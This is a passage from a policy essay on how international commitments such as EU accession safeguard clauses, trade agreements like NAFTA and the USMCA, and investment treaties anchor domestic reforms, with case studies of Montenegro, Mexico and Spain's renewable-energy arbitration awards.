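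Article 36 did not stop Croatia from changing its extradition law despite repeated warnings. With three days left before entry, postponement was hardly a realistic threat. After entry, Croatia had no equivalent of the CVM. Marović and Barbullushi find that Croatia has gone ahead with reforms that unlock EU money, while reforms affecting the media, prosecutors' independence and political appointments have been slow or have stalled.

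### The paper by five governments

Montenegro hopes to finish its negotiations in 2026 and join by the end of 2028 (OSW, *Catching the last train*, 2026). A Council working group began drafting Montenegro's accession treaty on 13 May, starting with technical changes to earlier treaties (Agence Europe, *EU Council’s ad hoc working group responsible for drafting Montenegro’s accession treaty*). Marta Kos, the enlargement commissioner, had already said that this treaty would be the first with a new kind of safeguard (European Western Balkans, 2026).

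In June, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg circulated an informal paper proposing a template for all future accession treaties. European Western Balkans, which saw the paper, reports that it called for a binding non-regression clause on EU values. If a new member broke the clause, or seemed about to, the EU would automatically respond with an infringement procedure, action over EU funds, or a new safeguard clause, depending on the case.

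The new safeguard clause would apply for longer than three years. It would be triggered by a serious shortcoming or backsliding in protecting the EU's values, including the rule of law, democratic principles and media freedom. According to European Western Balkans, the paper does not settle who would activate the clause and by what majority, exactly how long it would last, or how a country would get sanctions lifted.

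A non-regression clause would partly repeat the Repubblika ruling, which already forbids member states from weakening their protection of the rule of law. The paper's version would cover more of the EU's values and commit the Union in advance to responding. It would also make joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office a condition of entry.

The five governments also wanted to discuss temporary limits on new members' votes where decisions require unanimity, such as on foreign policy, the long-term budget and further enlargement. Agence Europe's *Benelux, France and Germany propose limiting voting rights of new countries* adds that they wanted safeguards against breaches of sincere cooperation, members' duty to help one another carry out EU law. A voting limit that applied from the first day regardless of a new member's conduct would give that country no extra reason to keep its reforms,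 but it would prevent the country from using its veto to bargain over its own funds.

The paper was also addressed to voters in the existing member states, because each state has to ratify the treaty. Subotić cites an EU survey from December 2025 in which 52 percent of EU citizens supported further enlargement, but majorities in Germany, France, Austria, Czechia and Belgium opposed it. In France, approval requires a referendum or a three-fifths majority in parliament.

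### The Commission's proposal

Kos previewed the Commission's plans in Zagreb on 25 August and promised stronger democratic safeguards (Bertuzzi, *Kos sets out new path for EU enlargement*, 2026). The Commission published the plans on 6 October. The lawyer Luke Dimitrios Spieker compares the proposed "institutional safeguard clauses" to an easier-to-use version of Article 7 for latecomers. In *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union* (2026), he writes that the clauses have a much broader scope than Article 7 and much lower thresholds for action.

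An informal Commission document then set out draft legal texts, as The New Union Post reported in *The non-paper outlining how new safeguard clauses would work* (2026). The proposals would put new members on probation for 15 years and allow the EU to suspend their voting rights, according to Euronews' *EU begins talks on tougher safeguards for newcomers* (2026). When governments began discussing the proposals in late October, they were asking whether they were even a "credible basis" for negotiation, according to The New Union Post's *EU members discuss safeguard clauses for new accessions* (2026).

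Ireland, which held the Council's rotating presidency, suggested a compromise of 10 years with a possible five-year extension. Euronews' *EU countries weigh shorter probation period for newcomers* (2026) reported on 16 November that governments still disagreed about suspending votes, monitoring before entry and how to trigger the measures, which would determine how easily the EU could punish a new member.

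By 25 November the draft treaty contained a 10-year probation period. The Commission also wanted to keep monitoring Montenegro after it joined, though some governments questioned what this would add, according to Euronews' *Commission wants to keep monitoring Montenegro after it joins the EU* (2026). If Montenegro joins at the end of 2028, its probation would last until the end of 2038, or until the end of 2043 with the five-year extension.

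### How long is long enough?

Hungary and Poland, which both joined on 1 May 2004, provide a rough test of these periods. A three-year clause would have expired in 2007, before Orbán returned to power. A ten-year clause would have covered nearly all of the term he began in 2010, when Fidesz remade the Constitutional Court and the media regulator, but would have expired about a year and a half before PiS won in Poland. A fifteen-year clause would have covered the main changes in both countries.

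Ireland's compromise would have helped in Poland only if governments had extended the clause by 2014. They would have had little reason to, because Tusk was then in his first spell as prime minister. A clause that governments can extend only when they already see a problem may expire just before one starts. A government could also wait out any fixed period, although few politicians with a large majority would want to delay for several years.

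Keeping a safeguard clause in force for a long period would not be enough by itself. EU governments never brought the Article 7 cases against Hungary and Poland to a vote, and they might have been just as reluctant to use the clause.

### Sanctions that don't need unanimity

Supporters of the new clauses want to stop one or two friendly governments from protecting a backsliding member. Marović and Barbullushi argue that the EU has succeeded where it used objective procedures, money and qualified majorities, and has failed where it relied on peer pressure. They propose that the Council impose sanctions by qualified majority, based on a Commission assessment.

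*Safeguards and post-accession conditionality for Montenegro* (Stratulat 2026), from the European Policy Centre in Brussels, goes further. It proposes that the Commission's measures take effect unless a qualified majority of the Council blocks them within a set time. This change would matter most for governments that would rather not take sides. Their abstentions would let a sanction go ahead, whereas under the ordinary rule an abstention counts against a sanction because it leaves the supporters short of their majority.

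A reversed majority would make sanctions more likely once the Commission had proposed them, but it would also make the Commission's willingness to act more important. It would not have made the Commission start Article 7 proceedings against Hungary or stopped it from releasing funds to Orbán's government in December 2023.

Sanctions that are easier to impose are also easier to misuse. Greece and Bulgaria held up North Macedonia's accession over its name and history, and OSW notes that Montenegro has disputes with Croatia. A member state might present a dispute with its neighbour as a concern about EU values, and a vague trigger for sanctions would make this easier. Montenegro's ambassador to the EU said in July that the country would back safeguards only if they rested on objective criteria for systemic breaches, as Bertuzzi reported in *Safeguards for new EU members need objective criteria,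 Montenegro's ambassador says* (2026).

### Equal members or members on probation

Italy, Austria, Croatia, Czechia, Greece, Slovakia and Slovenia answered the five governments with their own paper. According to a July report by European Western Balkans (2026), they rejected anything that might create an impression of "second-class" membership and warned that new requirements would discourage candidates and weaken the EU's influence in its neighbourhood. In the external incentives model, membership with fewer rights is a smaller reward.

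Kos replies that members who keep their promises will not notice the guarantees, according to Eunews. This argument is more convincing for sanctions that follow a breach than for limits on votes that apply from the start.

Spieker objects on constitutional grounds. The EU treaty allows an accession agreement to make the "adjustments" to the treaties that a country's admission requires. Spieker doubts that a special procedure for punishing new members counts as such an adjustment, and argues that it would violate the equality of member states and the underlying equality of their citizens. If Montenegro lost its vote for conduct that the EU tolerated in an older member, Montenegrins would have less say than other EU citizens only because their country joined later.

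Subotić replies that EU law has long accepted temporary differences between members. After 2004, some older members kept workers from new members out of their labour markets for up to seven years. Croatia's terms of entry barred its privatised shipyards from new rescue aid for at least ten years, and let the Commission order Croatia to recover any forbidden aid with compound interest. These are good precedents for a long period and a clearly stated penalty, but weaker ones for suspending a member's vote, which affects everything the EU decides.

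The 2026 clauses would apply only to countries that join later, even though the governments that prompted them were those of existing members. Subotić sees the clauses partly as a way to give the EU time to adopt stronger rules for all members before a newcomer's probation ends. But those rules would need the agreement of governments they could later be used against, and older members may feel less urgency once the clauses cover newcomers.

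Candidates will have no say in the safeguards, according to Euronews' *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards* (2026). This could weaken the anchor inside a candidate country. People may defend a clause they see as protecting their own courts, but a later government could campaign against a clause that people see as an insult. In BiEPAG's *Fair Safeguards for Montenegro’s EU Accession Treaty* (27 November 2026), Marović asks for safeguards that reassure existing members without creating a prolonged second tier of membership.

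### Three alternative designs

Subotić's proposal is the closest to the old clauses. It would keep the Commission in charge but extend the period to as much as ten years, which is more than two full terms of government. The accession treaty would name the conduct that could trigger sanctions, such as misusing EU funds or systematically undermining judges' independence, and list the likely penalties. Ideally, Subotić would also add a clause covering all the values in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union.

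Stratulat thinks abstract values make a poor trigger for sanctions and would focus the clause on institutions. The EU could act over serious and persistent threats to the independence of courts or prosecutors, or over a sustained failure to keep up the reforms a country made to close the negotiating chapters on justice. Possible measures include checking public procurement more closely, restricting access to EU programmes and temporarily suspending some kinds of mutual recognition. The Council could extend the clause by qualified majority after a review.

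In a brief published by the Balkans in Europe Policy Advisory Group (BiEPAG), Marović and Barbullushi put more weight on money. Their treaty would tie funds to concrete milestones. A country would gain or lose access to Schengen, EU agencies and parts of the internal market depending on its performance, but it would keep its vote. This design fits the record best, since withholding funds got Croatia to act within a week and won limited concessions even from Orbán. But it would probably have the same limit as the freeze on Hungary's funds, because a government may accept losing money if the reform threatens its hold on power.

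All of these clauses have to settle the same five points:

| Feature | Clauses for Bulgaria, Romania and Croatia | Proposals of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious harm to the internal market or to cooperation on justice, or an imminent risk of it | Backsliding on EU values, or specified damage to courts and other institutions |
| Decider | The Commission alone | Unsettled in the draft treaty; Marović and Barbullushi want a qualified majority to approve sanctions, Stratulat wants one to be needed to block them |
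| Sanction | Suspended recognition of licences or judgments; frozen funds | Similar measures, and possibly suspended voting rights |
| Duration | The EU had to act within three years of entry | Ten years in the draft treaty, with a possible five more |
| Way back | The Commission lifted the measure once the country complied | Reversible measures and regular reviews, in the think tanks' designs |

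## Trade agreements: market access that can be withdrawn

An EU member that breaks the EU's rules may lose money, but its companies can still sell freely to the rest of the Union. If a country commits in a trade agreement to a policy such as low tariffs or open bidding for public contracts and later reverses it, the country can lose access to its partner's market, because the partner can restore its own tariffs.

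Under most agreements, the partner must first ask for talks and then for a panel of arbitrators. It may raise tariffs only if the panel finds a breach and the other government doesn't correct it. The partner then chooses which products to tax. NAFTA, for example, required the United States to let Mexican trucks carry goods across the border, and a panel ruled in 2001 that the United States was in breach. When Congress stopped a trial programme for Mexican trucks in 2009, Mexico put tariffs on 89 American products with yearly sales to Mexico of about $2.4 billion. Fruit growers and makers of frozen potatoes, who had never had much interest in trucking rules, began pressing the US government to settle. The two governments reached a settlement in 2011, and Mexico removed the tariffs.

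In the earlier calculation, lost sales abroad make up most of S, the sanction for breach, and most of E, the cost of leaving. They also raise D, the domestic cost of repeal, because the exporters who would lose those sales will campaign against repeal. The longer an agreement lasts, the more companies come to depend on the foreign market.

All of this depends on the partner's ability to do real damage. Bown (2004) studied disputes under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). The complaining country's power, including its ability to retaliate, helped explain whether governments kept their promises to open their markets. Bown found only limited evidence that particular procedures made a difference beyond the existence of a forum for disputes.

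### Why a government would bind itself

*The Value of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Political Pressures* (Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare, 1996) explains why a government that listens to lobbies might do better by giving up its freedom to set tariffs, even though it could lower them on its own. As in the flood-plain example, people act on what they expect the government to do later, so investors put money into an industry they expect to win protection. By the time the industry asks for a tariff, the factories have been built. Its lobby has to offer the government enough in political contributions to make up for the harm the tariff will do from then on, but nobody compensates the government for the capital already sunk in the wrong industry.

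Suppose the government values a dollar of contributions as much as a dollar of national income. A tariff would lower national income by 10 and be worth 20 to the protected firms, and investment made in expectation of it has already wasted 6. The firms have to pay the government at least 10 to get the tariff, and the two sides bargain over the other 10. A weak government that gets a fifth of this collects 12 in all. It gains 2 from granting the tariff, but after the wasted 6 it is 4 worse off than if a treaty had ruled out tariffs before anyone invested. A strong government that gets four-fifths collects 18 and ends up 2 better off than under the treaty, so it would not want one. Its firms would also waste less on misplaced investment, since they could expect to keep little of the tariff's value.

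Arcand, Olarreaga and Zoratto (2011), in *Weak Governments and Trade Agreements*, tested this theory on pairs of countries that did or did not sign agreements. The theory implies that governments with little bargaining power should be the most eager to sign, provided they are moderately open to lobbying. A government that cares only about national welfare would refuse the tariff anyway, and one that cares only about contributions would rather keep collecting them. The data showed this pattern, most clearly for agreements with larger partners, which can withdraw more market access. Arcand and colleagues estimated that solving the commitment problem is worth an average of 1.8 percent of national income to governments, about as much as the usual estimates of the economic gains from trade. This rough estimate depends on their model, because nobody can directly observe what credibility is worth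 to a government.

The argument also holds without lobbying. In *Rules versus Discretion in Trade Policy* (Staiger and Tabellini, 1991), the government wants to protect the incomes of workers in an industry hurt by cheap imports. If it sets the tariff after workers have chosen whether to look for jobs elsewhere, it ignores the tariff's effect on that choice. Workers foresee the tariff, so too many of them stay in the industry.

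Staiger and Tabellini looked for this effect in American trade policy. The "escape clause" in US law lets the president protect an industry that imports are injuring. Because an industry can usually apply again after a year, the government keeps making decisions after workers and firms have made their choices. In the Tokyo Round, the GATT negotiations completed in 1979, the government instead exempted some industries from a general formula for cutting tariffs and was then bound by the result. A government able to commit should give less protection where a tariff would keep a lot of labour in the wrong industry. Staiger and Tabellini found no sign of this in the 40 escape-clause decisions. They found some evidence of it across the 201 Tokyo Round industries, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the four main versions of the test. In a later paper, Staiger and Tabellini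 (1999), *Do Gatt Rules Help Governments Make Domestic Commitments?*, they concluded that the international rules had helped the US government make commitments to its own firms and workers.

### Mexico before NAFTA

Until the mid-1980s, Mexico had one of the world's more closed economies. President José López Portillo announced in 1979 that the country would join GATT, then changed his mind a few months later. During the debt crisis of 1982, the government required a permit for every import. Liberalisation began in earnest in 1985 under Miguel de la Madrid. *The Political Economy of Mexico's Entry into NAFTA* (Tornell and Esquivel, 1997) reports that import permits protected 92 percent of domestic production in mid-1985 and 20 percent in 1990. Over the same years, the average tariff on manufactured goods fell from 34 percent to 14 percent.

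Mexico had mostly opened its manufacturing sector to trade before NAFTA took effect in January 1994, and American tariffs were already low, at about 4 percent. Economic models predicted that the agreement would raise Mexican income by only 1 to 3 percent, or 5 to 8 percent if it brought in foreign capital. Tornell and Esquivel asked why President Carlos Salinas spent so much political effort on such a modest gain. They argued that he wanted a commitment device that would force Mexico to carry out the reforms it had not yet dared to make.

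Farming was the hardest of these. Maize and beans took up about 70 percent of Mexico's arable land, and the government had protected both with import permits until 1993. The ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) relied for votes on the network that handed out this protection. In 1988 Salinas won 77 percent of the vote in the most rural areas but only 34 percent in the most urban ones. Any PRI president would therefore be tempted to put off opening agriculture. NAFTA set a timetable for cutting tariffs on maize and beans to zero within 15 years, so delay would mean breaking an international agreement, whether the PRI or a rival party was in power.

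The timetable also gave other groups time to grow strong enough to defend the policy. Mexico's manufactured exports rose from $5 billion in 1985 to $24 billion in 1994, when they made up 70 percent of all exports. Privatisation and looser rules on foreign investment created new owners whose profits depended on open borders. Tornell and Esquivel expected these owners to finance politicians who supported open trade and to back the opposition if a government tried to reverse it. In a published comment on the chapter, the economist Wontack Hong asked why the old protected elites had not moved into exporting. If they had, the new groups would have faced fewer opponents.

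### The peso crisis as a test

Within a year, in December 1994, the peso collapsed, and the economy shrank by about 6 percent in 1995. In 1982 Mexico had responded to a shortage of foreign currency by closing its borders to nearly all imports. This time it kept cutting tariffs on schedule for the United States and Canada, but raised them to as much as 35 percent on about 500 products from countries with which it had no trade agreement. Most of these products were clothing, shoes and leather goods.

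The same government treated partners and non-partners differently in the same crisis, which is unusually good evidence that the agreement made a difference. A general belief in free trade would not explain why it raised any tariffs. WTO rules did not prevent the increases, because Mexico had promised only to keep its tariffs below certain ceilings, which were far above the rates it was charging.

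But Mexico had another reason to treat the United States well. Early in 1995 the United States and international lenders put together about $50 billion in credit lines and loan guarantees for Mexico. Tornell and Esquivel credit American companies with investments in Mexico for the speed of this rescue. If they are right, NAFTA had already created defenders in both countries. However, the rescue makes it impossible to tell how Mexico would have behaved if only NAFTA's penalties had been at stake.

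The commitment also outlasted the PRI government that made it. The party lost the presidency in 2000, but the last tariffs on maize and beans still ended on schedule in January 2008, despite large protests by farmers. Andrés Manuel López Obrador had campaigned in 2006 against opening the market for those two crops. After he became president in 2018, his government ratified NAFTA's successor, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which kept the market open.

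### Evidence from other countries

Foreign investment is one way to measure credibility, since a company that builds a factory abroad is betting that the host country's policies will last. Büthe and Milner (2014), in *Foreign Direct Investment and Institutional Diversity in Trade Agreements*, studied 122 developing and post-communist countries from 1971 to 2007. They compared each country with itself over time and controlled for factors such as growth, political instability and WTO membership. Their estimates imply that each additional trade agreement in force eventually raised yearly foreign investment by just over 0.25 percent of national income. This effect was substantial, since such investment averaged just over 3 percent of national income in developing countries towards the end of the period. It built up gradually, as one would expect if investors needed time to see that a government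 was keeping its word.

To test whether investors came only for the larger market, Büthe and Milner weighted each agreement by the size of the partners' economies. Once they accounted for the number of agreements, the weighted measures had no clear effect on investment. Ratified agreements, and those with investment clauses or a procedure for settling disputes, attracted more investment than agreements without these features. Büthe and Milner therefore attribute the increase in investment to credibility.

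This result fits the theory poorly in one respect. If governments keep their promises because they fear losing a valuable market, agreements with large economies should be the most credible, as Arcand and colleagues argue. A measure weighted by market size should capture that fear as well as the attraction of more customers. Perhaps investors care more about clear rules and a tribunal than about who might retaliate. The selection problem also remains. A government that has come to favor reform may both reform and sign an agreement, so investors may be responding to the reforms rather than to the agreement.

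Heiwai Tang and Shang-Jin Wei found a more direct link between commitments and growth when they studied countries joining GATT or the WTO. Some former colonies could join GATT with hardly any negotiation, but other applicants had to make many commitments, often on matters well beyond tariffs. Joining raised incomes only in the countries that had to make these commitments, and the commitments helped most where governance was poor. Here too, governments willing to spend years negotiating difficult reforms were probably more determined than those that joined with little negotiation.

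Leonardo Baccini and Johannes Urpelainen studied leaders of developing countries that negotiated agreements with the United States or the EU. Leaders who had recently taken office were especially likely to seek such agreements, and liberal economic reforms tended to follow. Baccini and Urpelainen argue that a treaty with a major power makes reforms harder to reverse and brings benefits, including aid, that a leader can use to win over groups that the reforms would otherwise hurt. For a leader at the start of a term, these benefits may matter as much as making the reforms hard to reverse.

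### Can a tariff protect a labour law?

All these studies concern economic policy, where the trading partner has an obvious interest in enforcement. The partner has less reason to enforce a reform that mainly benefits people inside the country. Labour rights are the best-tested example of such a reform, because American unions want them enforced abroad to protect their members from cheaper competition.

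The first attempt failed. In 2008 American and Guatemalan unions complained that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws, which its trade agreement with the United States required it to do. The panel ruled against the United States in 2017. It accepted that Guatemala had failed to enforce court orders in favour of dismissed workers at eight workplaces, but the agreement covered only failures that formed a sustained or recurring pattern and affected trade between the parties. The United States had proved an effect on trade at just one workplace, which was not enough to establish a pattern.

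The USMCA's drafters tried to prevent this from happening again. Many Mexican employers had signed contracts with unions their workers had never chosen, which helped keep wages low. The agreement listed the reforms Mexico would make, and Mexico passed them in May 2019. They included new labour courts, secret ballots for choosing union leaders, and a vote on every existing collective contract within four years. López Obrador's government also wanted higher wages, so the reforms had domestic support as well as foreign pressure behind them. Democrats in the US Congress still would not approve the agreement until the three governments strengthened its enforcement.

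The result was a complaint procedure for individual factories. Anyone can petition the US government, claiming that a Mexican plant is denying its workers the right to organise. If the United States finds the claim credible, it asks Mexico to investigate, and Mexico has ten days to say whether it will and 45 days to complete the investigation. Meanwhile, the United States can delay the final customs settlement on the factory's goods. If the two governments disagree, a panel decides. The factory may lose its tariff-free access, and repeated violations can lead to a ban on its goods. Under the USMCA's general labour rules, a violation is presumed to affect trade unless the accused government shows otherwise.

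The United States first used the procedure in May 2021, over a General Motors plant in Silao, where someone had destroyed ballots during a vote on the contract. The workers rejected the contract in a new vote that August. The following February they elected an independent union, which soon won a pay rise of 8.5 percent. The process took about a year, compared with nine years for the Guatemala case. By early 2025 the United States had invoked the procedure more than 30 times.

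The factory-level procedure works against a problem that weakened the EU's accession conditions. Governments in the Western Balkans could pass the laws the EU wanted and then not apply them. In Mexico, a worker who sees the law ignored can trigger a penalty on the employer. The procedure would be less useful against outright repeal, because removing tariff preferences one plant at a time does little to punish a government for changing the law. The United States could bring an ordinary dispute over a repeal, but only if it chose to. The procedure also applies mostly to Mexico, because it covers an American plant only if the plant is already subject to an order from the US labour board.

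### The EU and Britain after Brexit

When Britain left the EU's single market, the other members feared that it would undercut them by lowering its standards. The trade agreement that took effect in 2021 therefore contains a non-regression clause. Neither side may weaken its protection of workers or the environment below its level at the end of 2020 if doing so affects trade or investment between them. Failing to enforce an existing law also counts as weakening protection. If one side ignores the findings of a panel of experts, the other can withdraw some of its trade concessions.

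The clause's wording on trade is close to the wording on which the case against Guatemala failed. A British government could repeal a rule that mattered a great deal to hospital or school workers with little risk of a penalty, because an effect on exports would be hard to show. The clause also covers only the level of protection in place on a fixed date, while the Repubblika ruling protects later improvements too.

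A separate "rebalancing" clause covers future changes in the two sides' rules. If their rules on labour, the environment or subsidies come to differ so much that trade or investment suffers materially, the side that loses out can respond with proportionate measures, such as tariffs. It needs reliable evidence, but it doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the agreement. The other side can take the matter to a tribunal, which has 30 days to rule. Britain therefore remains free to change its laws, but it may face measures that offset the commercial advantage it gains. The same applies if the EU raises its standards and Britain doesn't.

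The drawback for a reformer is that the size of the penalty depends on the harm to trade, not on the importance of the reform. Such a clause would give considerable protection to a law against cheap, polluting factories but almost none to a law on fair court hearings.

### Mexico's courts and regulators

Mexico's judges were in the second position. In August 2024, the American ambassador warned that a plan to have voters elect every judge in the country would threaten the trade relationship. President López Obrador responded by declaring a "pause" in relations with the embassy. In September, his last month in office, his party, Morena, used its large majority to write the plan into the constitution. Critics expected this to put the courts under the party's influence. The first elections, in June 2025, filled the whole Supreme Court and about half of the other federal judgeships, with a turnout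 of about 13 percent.

No trading partner withdrew market access over Mexico's switch to elected judges. The USMCA requires impartial tribunals for certain matters, including labour disputes, but it doesn't specify how countries should choose their judges. Foreign investors might claim compensation if an elected judge treated them unfairly, but that would not restore the old courts. The governing party gained a lot from the change and faced almost no agreed penalty. Mexico's exporters worried about legal uncertainty, but they could not point to any lost tariff preference.

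Mexico's abolition of its independent regulators is more revealing, because the USMCA covered only some of them. In December 2024 Morena's majority removed seven autonomous bodies from the constitution, including those for competition, telecommunications and public access to information. The USMCA requires each country to have a competition authority and a telecommunications regulator. Partly because of these requirements, legislators amended the plan so that the bodies replacing those two would keep some technical independence. The access-to-information institute had no such protection, and its work passed to a government ministry. The agreement seems to have preserved some independence for the regulators it covered, though less than they had before.

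### When the enforcer breaks the agreement

NAFTA was a strong anchor for Mexico because the United States bought most of Mexico's exports and could do it great harm by closing the border. Mexico cannot do comparable harm to the United States. The tariffs it imposed in the trucking dispute worked because the US government wanted to start complying with the agreement again.

President Trump signed the USMCA, a trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, into law in 2020. In March 2025 his administration put tariffs of 25 percent on most goods from both countries, citing migration and drugs. Within days it exempted goods that met the agreement's rules of origin, which set how much of a product must come from North America. It did not extend that exemption to its tariffs on steel and aluminium, which reached 50 percent in June.

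Unlike NAFTA, the USMCA has a 16-year term, which the three governments could extend to 2042 at a joint review due on 1 July 2026. White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026) reports that Mexico and Canada supported an extension but the United States refused. In *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026), the US trade representative blamed the agreement's "shortcomings" and American trade deficits. The USMCA remains in force, but the governments must now review it every year until they extend it or it expires in July 2036. Any of them can also leave on six months' notice, as the Wilson Center's *What 'Not Renewed' Means* explains.

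Three weeks later the United States announced new tariffs on nearly $20 billion of Canadian goods. The stated reasons included Canada's tariffs on American cars, steel and aluminium (KSL, *US, Mexico resume USMCA trade talks as Trump hits Canada with new tariffs*, 2026). Canada had imposed many of these in response to American tariffs, so the United States was punishing it partly for retaliating. The new 50 percent rate was still in place in early November (Mendoza, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*, 2026). Meanwhile, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, praised Mexico for not retaliating. A country that enforces an agreement against a much larger partner may fare worse than one that doesn't respond to the breach.

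Mexico's restraint helped preserve most of its access. Its economy minister, Marcelo Ebrard, said in July that more than 80 percent of the country's exports would stay exempt from a new set of American duties because they met the rules of origin, according to Xinhua's *Mexico reports progress in trilateral trade pact review* (2026). The rest would continue to face a 10 percent duty. The USMCA was therefore still valuable to Mexico, and in one way more valuable than before, because exporters in countries without such an exemption faced the full duties.

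But this access now depends on other conditions. In the talks, American negotiators have asked that half the value of every North American-built car come from the United States, and they want Mexico to keep out goods from China. Mexico imposed 50 percent tariffs on Chinese cars in January 2026. These demands would not discourage a Mexican government from weakening its courts or regulators. If Mexico may face new tariffs whether or not it keeps its earlier reforms, the agreement gives it little reason to keep them.

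The uncertainty also threatens the business support that was supposed to protect open trade. General Motors now makes two Chevrolet models in Mexico that it plans to start building in the United States in 2027. Victor Herrera, chief economist of Mexico's association of finance executives, predicted that investment would not recover until renewal was final (Gugarats 2026). Tornell and Esquivel expected NAFTA to grow stronger as more exporters came to depend on it. Support for an agreement can also shrink if firms expect it to lapse and move their factories elsewhere.

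By September Mexico was close to an interim deal that would trade concessions for tariff relief. Baker Pineda (2026), in *What Would an Interim U.S.-Mexico Trade Deal Actually Involve?*, notes that these concessions could become the starting point for all of North America. In early December Greer said the three countries might reach an interim agreement at the G20 summit (EconoTimes, *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20*, 2026). The three leaders can restore the full 16-year term at any time by confirming it in writing. That would remove the 2036 expiry date but would not stop a president from imposing tariffs while the agreement is in force.

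## Investment treaties: compensation owed to private claimants

The United States could have used its trade agreement to punish Mexico for reversing reforms, but it mostly used tariffs for its own purposes. Under an investment treaty, a foreign company that has invested in the country can enforce the treaty itself by claiming compensation from the state, without its home government's approval.

Pairs of states have negotiated more than 3,000 investment treaties, according to *Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?* (Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki, 2020). The paper traces the need for them to what economists call the obsolescing bargain. A government that wants a mine offers a foreign company good terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move it, and the government may decide the terms were too generous and raise the company's taxes, or even seize the mine. Companies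 that foresee this stay away. This is the same problem as with the levees on the flood plain, and the treaty is meant to solve it by making the government compensate the company if it changes the terms.

### From the promise to the payment

Most investment treaties forbid a state from taking a foreign investor's property without paying for it, or treating the investor worse than local companies. Expropriation can be indirect, as when a new rule makes a business almost worthless without changing who owns it. States also promise "fair and equitable treatment", a vaguer standard that investors invoke more often than any other. Some tribunals have found that a state breaks this promise if it abruptly changes rules it had encouraged investors to rely on.

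An investor with a complaint usually has to wait a few months for negotiations, but in most cases it can then start an investor-state arbitration without going through the country's own courts. It most often does so at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Each side normally chooses one arbitrator, and a third presides. If the investor wins, the tribunal works out what the investment would have been worth had the state kept its promise, and orders the state to pay the difference. The losing side can ask an ICSID committee to annul the award, but only on narrow grounds such as an improperly formed tribunal.

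If the state refuses to pay, the investor can look for the state's property in other countries. The ICSID Convention requires every member state to enforce the payment as if one of its own courts had ordered it, according to Howard Kennedy's *The UK Supreme Court clarifies state immunity in ICSID award enforcement*. In March 2026 the UK Supreme Court rejected arguments by Spain and Zimbabwe that state immunity prevented English courts from registering awards against them. Even after registering an award, English courts treat the seizure of a state's property as a separate question, according to Hill Dickinson's *Supreme Court dismisses state immunity defence to registration of ICSID arbitration awards* (2026). Embassies and warships are generally off limits, so creditors look for commercial property such as rents and fees.

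Private claimants make enforcement more likely, but a company wants its money back and may not care about the reform itself. It will drop the claim for a large enough payment, or for a licence of its own, and everyone else who relied on the old law will get nothing.

Companies planning very large projects often also ask for a stabilisation clause in their contract with the state. One kind freezes the law for that project. If the royalty on copper is 5 percent when the company signs and parliament later raises it to 8 percent, the company keeps paying 5 percent. Under the other kind, the company pays the new rate and the government makes up the extra cost in some other way. These clauses can last for decades, but they protect only the company that signed the contract.

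A treaty's survival clause protects existing investments after a state leaves. The best-known example is in the Energy Charter Treaty of 1994, which covers energy investments across much of Europe and Central Asia and keeps protecting them for 20 years after a member's exit. A government therefore gains little by leaving to escape claims from investors already in the country. Investments made after the exit have no protection, so the commitment gradually covers less of the economy.

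### Spain's payments for renewable energy

In 2007 Spain guaranteed solar and wind producers generous payments for their electricity, and investors built far more capacity than the government had planned. The Socialist government behind the guarantee began cutting the payments in 2010, and its conservative successor repealed the scheme in 2013. Anchors are supposed to prevent both kinds of reversal, by a government tempted to abandon its own policy and by a successor with different priorities.

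Investors who sued in Spanish courts over these cuts lost in almost every case, according to *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (Silván and Manzanedo, 2025). Foreign investors could also bring claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, and they did much better. *2025 Arbitration Year In Review* (Gómez, Mateo Pavía and Aránguez, 2026) counts 52 claims, of which Spain had lost 27, though some of these awards were still under challenge. Crónica Económica reports that 26 final awards total €1,562 million, plus €318 million in legal costs, interest and fees. By May 2026 the unpaid total had grown to more than €2.3 billion with interest and costs, according to *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (Euro Weekly News, 2026).

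Spain has paid very little of the €1,562 million. Its first payment, in June 2025, was about €32 million, or 2 percent. It was for an award that the Japanese company JGC had sold to Blasket Renewable Investments, an American firm that buys such claims. Gómez and colleagues describe the payment as voluntary and note that EU state-aid rules did not block it because JGC was from outside the Union.

Most of the other awards belong to investors from elsewhere in the EU, and the EU has stopped Spain from paying them. In March 2025 the European Commission decided that a €101 million award to the investment company Antin was illegal state aid and ordered Spain not to pay Antin or anyone who bought the claim. Paying the award would therefore break EU law.

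Courts outside the EU have mostly sided with the investors. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal against a ruling that let American courts enforce the awards, as Troutman's *After Twin Cert Denials, D.C. Courts Cement Path for Enforcing Arbitral Awards* (2026) explains. By October American courts had issued 13 judgments against Spain, according to El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026). Economía Digital's *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU por el conflicto* (2026) put the debt creditors could now enforce at about €935 million.

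By August, creditors had identified 400 Spanish assets they might seize (Morcillo, *Los acreedores de España por las renovables se preparan para cobrar*, 2026). During the football World Cup in the United States, an American fund pursued companies with financial ties to Spain's national team (Micheletti, *Spain dismisses threat World Cup team's assets could be seized*, 2026). A foreign ministry would be unlikely to do this to an ally over solar subsidies. But seizures can fail. In October, a Belgian court ruled for Spain against Blasket, and Spain recovered €75.7 million (Economía Digital, *España logra una victoria judicial en Bélgica por los laudos renovables*, 2026).

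Spain abolished the 2007 scheme despite the treaty, but the claims seem to have had some effect on policy. In 2019 Spain guaranteed older plants a return of about 7.4 percent until 2031, on condition that owners with claims gave them up. The penalty came too late to be a strong deterrent to repeal, since the conservatives who abolished the scheme left office in 2018, seven years before Spain made its first payment. When tribunals are slow, a government that had no part in the decision can end up paying for it.

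### Italy and the Ombrina Mare oilfield

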